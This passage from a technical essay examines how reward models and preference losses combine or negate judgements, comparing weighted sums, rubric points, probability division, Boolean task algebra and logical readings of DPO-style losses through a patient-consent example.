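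Developers can handle some conditions outside the sum by choosing the rules according to the type of request. Suppose they assign the employer's request to "comply" when the patient has agreed and to "hard refusal" when she has refused. Sending the record can then raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second. A person or system still has to find the consent form before choosing the rules.

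The ranking can also express outer negation, since a "less good" response is not unacceptable. But weights fitted only to reproduce the ranking would lose the boundary between "less good" and unacceptable, because a ranking doesn't fix a zero point. None of the three types fits a case where the patient has agreed and nobody is owed an answer, because "comply" favours sending and both kinds of refusal favour declining. Developers could add a fourth type that ranks sending and a courteous refusal as equally good.

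Rubrics such as HealthBench are also weighted sums, but people choose the weights instead of fitting them by regression. Suppose a clinic's rubric deducts 8 points for disclosing medical information, and the clinic wants to add that the assistant may send this patient's record. The table shows the totals after different additions to the rubric.

| Criterion added | Sending | Declining |
|---|---|---|
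| None | −8 | 0 |
| "Either sends the record or declines", +8 | 0 | 8 |
| "Sends the record with the patient's consent", +8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sends the record with the patient's consent", +10 | 2 | 0 |

The criterion that sounds most like a permission doesn't change the difference between the two replies' scores, because both meet it. To permit sending, the clinic has to reward it by exactly the size of the penalty, which is 8 points. A reward of 10 points would favor sending rather than just permit it.

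A written principle can avoid this arithmetic. Yu and colleagues allow a principle to list several criteria in order of priority, such as "Follow the patient's decision, and among replies that do, prefer the most helpful." If the reward model interprets this principle correctly, no amount of helpfulness can outweigh the patient's decision.

### Agreement among judges

Developers also combine different judges' answers to the same question. An average hides disagreement, but the algorithm behind Yu and colleagues' benchmark leaves some comparisons undecided. It looks for the longest sequence of responses, in the order one judge gave them, in which enough judges agreed with the order of every pair. Yu and colleagues give three out of four judges as an example threshold.

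Suppose four judges all rank reply A first, but two put B above C and two put C above B. An average might tie B with C. The consensus method keeps either "A, then B" or "A, then C" and drops the remaining reply, so it records no verdict between B and C. It also loses the unanimous preference for A over the dropped reply. Recording "A above B" and "A above C" separately would preserve both unanimous comparisons while leaving B and C unranked. A scalar reward model trained on either record would still have to rank B against C.

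### Multiplying and dividing probabilities

Researchers who generate images have worked out another way to combine concepts. In *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020), separate models learn concepts such as "smiling" and "black hair", and each gives more probability to images that fit its concept. The method combines them as follows, where ∝ means "proportional to":

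- A and B: p(x | A) · p(x | B)
- A or B: p(x | A) + p(x | B)
- B and not A: ∝ p(x | B) / p(x | A)^α

The number α sets the strength of the negation. The products and sums need rescaling so that the probabilities of all images add up to one.

Multiplication is closely related to the weighted sum. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Adding two scores therefore multiplies two such factors, and subtracting a score divides by its factor, so dividing by a concept has the same effect as giving it a negative weight.

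Dividing by p(x | A) alone produces chaotic textures instead of pictures. The less an image resembles A, the larger 1/p(x | A) becomes, and there is no limit to the images that don't resemble A. The total is therefore infinite, so the values can't be rescaled into probabilities. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) points out that the negation of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise. To address this, it combines the negated concept with others that keep the image realistic.

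When applied to moral verdicts, division treats "not wrong" as meaning "as far from wrong as possible". Suppose a patient has agreed to disclosure, and for each of three replies to the employer, a model estimates the probability w that the reply is wrong.

| Reply | w | Dividing by w | Multiplying by 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the record | 0.02 | 50 | 0.98 |
| Declines | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
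| Sends another patient's record by mistake | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The first two replies are both almost certainly acceptable, yet division multiplies the odds of declining over sending by 20. Multiplying by 1 − w barely changes those odds and cuts the third reply to a twentieth of its original weight. Subtracting w from one therefore gives outer negation, while division favours whichever reply has the lowest w. The subtraction needs a well-calibrated w, which can't be obtained from comparisons alone. It also doesn't distinguish an evenly disputed reply from an unjudged one if both have a w of 0.5.

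### The Boolean task algebra

A Boolean algebra is a system in which "and", "or" and "not" obey the laws of classical logic. For example, a statement and its negation are never both true, and one of them always is. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, constructed one from rewards. If r_A and r_B are the rewards that two tasks give for the same outcome, then

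- A and B: min(r_A, r_B)
- A or B: max(r_A, r_B)
- not A: top + bottom − r_A

where "top" and "bottom" are the highest and lowest rewards that any task in the set gives for that outcome.

Taking the minimum of two scores, instead of their sum, removes the credit for meeting only one condition. Suppose one task gives 1 point for ending on the left of a map, another gives 1 point for ending at the bottom, and both give 0 elsewhere. The top left corner satisfies only the first task, so its average score is half a point and its minimum is 0. Similarly, the minimum of "sends the record" and "the patient has not consented" is high only when both hold, so it captures the interaction that separate terms lack.

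The construction assumes that all the tasks share the same environment, that every action has a predictable result, and that the tasks differ only in their rewards for final outcomes. For all the laws of logic to hold, each outcome must also receive either the top or the bottom reward, but the formulas still give correct rewards and values for combined tasks without this condition.

An agent that has learned two tasks in the ordinary way may be unable to satisfy both at once. For each task, it has learned only the value of the best outcome it can reach, and the best outcome for one task may fail the other. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train the agent to estimate the value of reaching each possible outcome, with a large penalty for ending at a different one. The same formulas then apply to these values, and the agent can carry out the combined task without further training.

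In a test in a maze of four rooms, an agent learned to reach the top rooms and to reach the left rooms. It could then carry out all 16 tasks that "and", "or" and "not" can build from those two. In a version with 40 possible destinations, the agent needed to learn 7 basic tasks, compared with 40 for an earlier method that could express only "or". In a video game with objects of different shapes and colours, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also collect objects that were blue or square but not both.

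Negating a task has a different effect from withdrawing it. Negating "reach a room on the left" gives the agent the task of reaching a room on the right, which is inner negation. To make the left optional, a developer would need "left or not left", which gives every room the top reward. When an act is optional, the agent's choice depends on the other penalties it faces. Here each step reduces the reward by a tenth of a point, so the agent would head for the nearest room.

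Later work has simplified the algebra and identified its limits. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that when actions have predictable results and there are two reward levels, the agent needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every outcome is desirable and one in which none is. A developer can then combine sets of desired outcomes instead of numbers, and look up the values for each outcome. The paper also describes Skill Machines, a 2024 extension that adds instructions about timing, such as delivering coffee before collecting the mail.

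Whether actions have predictable results matters more than the first experiments suggested. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents that sometimes slipped in the wrong direction still did almost as well as possible. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that when actions have random results, every non-empty set of desired outcomes may require a different best action. Sixteen outcomes form 65,535 such sets. In their maze with 16 destinations, performance fell as slipping became more common, and it fell faster with the original formulas than with sets.

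They suspect that negation causes much of the difference. The minimum and maximum return one of their inputs, whereas the complement combines three estimates, for the task, the top and the bottom. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.1, the result can be wrong by 0.3. The advantage of sets disappeared in the video game, and they attribute this to its simpler tasks.

These experiments used agents in mazes and games, so applying the algebra to reward models is an inference. Writing a single reply fits most of the algebra's assumptions, since adding a word has a predictable result and the reward model usually scores only the finished text. In best-of-n sampling, a developer could simply compute the combined score of each candidate. An assistant that waits for colleagues and patients to answer works in a less predictable environment.

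Scores from separate reward models also need a common scale. Suppose reply A scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for privacy, and reply B scores 3 and 1.5. B has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. If the privacy model's scores all fall by 3, which changes none of its comparisons, A has the higher minimum, 1 to −1.5. A has the higher sum both times. Changing a model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect which reply has the higher weighted sum, but it can affect which reply scores higher when the judgements are combined with "and" or "or".

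### What the midpoint means

The complement doesn't turn an ordinary preference score into "not wrong", because it reverses the ranking just as a change of sign does.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the complement of r is 1 + (−1) − r = −r. Whether that is the right negation depends on what the ends of the scale mean.

| Score for sending | Scale from "wrong" to "not wrong" | Scale from "bad" to "good" |
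|---|---|---|
| −1 | Sending is wrong. | Sending is bad. |
| 0 | There is no verdict. | Sending is neither bad nor good. |
| 1 | Sending is not wrong. | Sending is good. |

Exchanging the ends of a scale from "wrong" to "not wrong" gives outer negation, because the ends are contradictories. "Bad" and "good" are contraries, so exchanging them replaces a judgement with its opposite. If developers treat "bad" as forbidden and "good" as required, this exchange becomes inner negation, which turns "must not send" into "must send".

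The midpoint is its own negation on both scales, because −0 is 0. On a scale from "wrong" to "not wrong", it can stand for "no verdict", since an annotator who can't decide whether sending is wrong also can't decide whether it is not wrong. On a scale from "bad" to "good", it already stands for an optional act, which fits because if sending is optional, so is not sending. Using it there for undecided cases as well would give the case with the missing consent form the same score as the case with the consenting patient.

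Adding a midpoint also breaks the laws that gave the algebra its name. Suppose it is wrong to post a record on a public website, whether or not the patient has agreed that her employer may see it. A developer writes this as two rules, one for patients who agreed and one for patients who didn't. Let 1 mean true, −1 false and 0 undecided. When the form is missing, the score for "posting is wrong" is

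max(min(0, 1), min(−0, 1)) = 0

The algebra gives no verdict, even though posting is wrong in either case. Silk's set of orderings gives the right answer because posting is wrong in every ordering.

A developer could restore the laws by applying a threshold to every score before combining them, as the Safe RLHF threshold allows, but no case could then remain undecided. If the developer instead kept separate counts of evidence for and against wrongness, negation would swap the two counts. A case with no evidence on either side would therefore be unchanged by negation, as would a case with a count of 5 on each side.

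### The logic of preference losses

Another approach starts from the training loss and works out what logical formula it contains. In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) did this for losses that train a language model directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation. They treat "this response is a valid output" as a statement, and take the language model's probability for the response, P, as the probability that the statement is true. "Not" becomes 1 − P and "and" becomes multiplication. To find the probability of a longer formula, they add up the weights of all the cases in which it is true.

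Many published losses share the formula "if the rejected response is valid, the chosen response is valid too", but they differ in which cases they count. Suppose an annotator chose declining over sending, and the language model gives declining a probability of 0.8 and sending 0.4. Whole responses usually have much smaller probabilities unless developers adjust for length. CPO and ORPO are two published losses, shown here without the extra terms their developers add. The last column is a version that Richardson and colleagues derived by counting every case.

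| Case | Weight | CPO | ORPO | Every case counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only declining is valid | 0.48 | for | for | for |
| Both are valid | 0.32 | for and against | not counted | for |
| Neither is valid | 0.12 | not counted | not counted | for |
| Only sending is valid | 0.08 | against | against | against |
| Weight for ÷ weight against | | 2 | 6 | 11.5 |
| Loss | | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The losses differ most on the case of the consenting patient, where both replies are acceptable. ORPO leaves this case out, CPO counts it on both sides, and the last version counts it as a success. Direct preference optimisation uses a longer formula that also depends on which responses are valid under the original language model. Richardson and colleagues find the formula's choice of cases hard to justify from first principles.

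According to the analysis, the zero point is missing because a comparison establishes only a conditional between two verdicts, not either verdict itself. We can't infer from "if sending is acceptable, declining is acceptable" whether either act is acceptable. If an annotator also marks sending as acceptable, declining must be acceptable too. If she marks declining as unacceptable, sending must also be unacceptable. But if she marks declining as acceptable, sending could still be acceptable or unacceptable.

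The losses are also the same for two replies that are probably valid as for two that are probably invalid. If the language model gives both replies a probability of 0.8, CPO and ORPO each have a loss of 0.69, and the version that counts every case has a loss of 0.17. If it gives both a probability of 0.2, all three losses are unchanged.

The conditional also depends on the quality of the comparison behind it. An annotator may choose a fluent reply with a subtle breach of privacy over a curt refusal. The loss would then encode "if the curt refusal is valid, the breach is valid", which is false if "valid" means morally acceptable. Richardson and colleagues instead explain validity as having a high enough probability in the model's output, and a language model can give a high probability to a reply that wrongs someone. Their logic can't express what the annotator has judged, so it can't represent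 the absence of a verdict.

The method analyses losses and doesn't show what a network has learned from them. The Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model has the same form as CPO, with scores in place of log probabilities. The shared conditional plausibly carries over to reward models, although scores can be positive and log probabilities can't. Richardson and colleagues calculate that about 4.3 billion losses can be defined from the four probabilities used in direct preference optimisation. In a small experiment with a half-billion-parameter language model, one of their new losses won 52% of comparisons against CPO, but they didn't test moral verdicts.

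### The methods compared

The table shows how each way of combining or dividing judgements does on four tests. To pass the outer negation test, a method has to represent "not wrong" without turning it into "required".

| Method | Outer negation | No verdict | Conditionals | Evidence on trained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features or rubric points | No. A negative weight penalises a feature. | No. A zero weight may reflect acceptance or a lack of data. | Only if a single feature includes the condition, or developers switch rules by type of request. | Go and colleagues measured robustness and win rates, but not negation. |
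| Dividing probabilities | No. It favours the opposite. | No. | Not through division itself. | None. The experiments generated images. |
| Minimum, maximum and complement | Yes, on a scale from "wrong" to "not wrong". | Yes, at the midpoint, but some laws of logic then fail. | Yes. "If A, then B" is the maximum of "not A" and B. | None. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested agents in a maze and a game. |
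| Threshold fixed by labels | Yes. | No. Every response falls on one side. | Only if the model has learned how the fact and the act interact. | The Safe RLHF cost model was accurate on its own test data and poor on some other data. |
| Separate evidence for and against | Yes. | Yes, if both outputs stay low on unfamiliar requests. | Only if the model has learned how the fact and the act interact. | None. The design is a proposal. |
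| Preference losses read as formulas | Only as "not valid", which concerns the model's output. | No. | Yes, between the rejected response and the chosen one. | None. Richardson and colleagues analysed losses and trained a small language model. |
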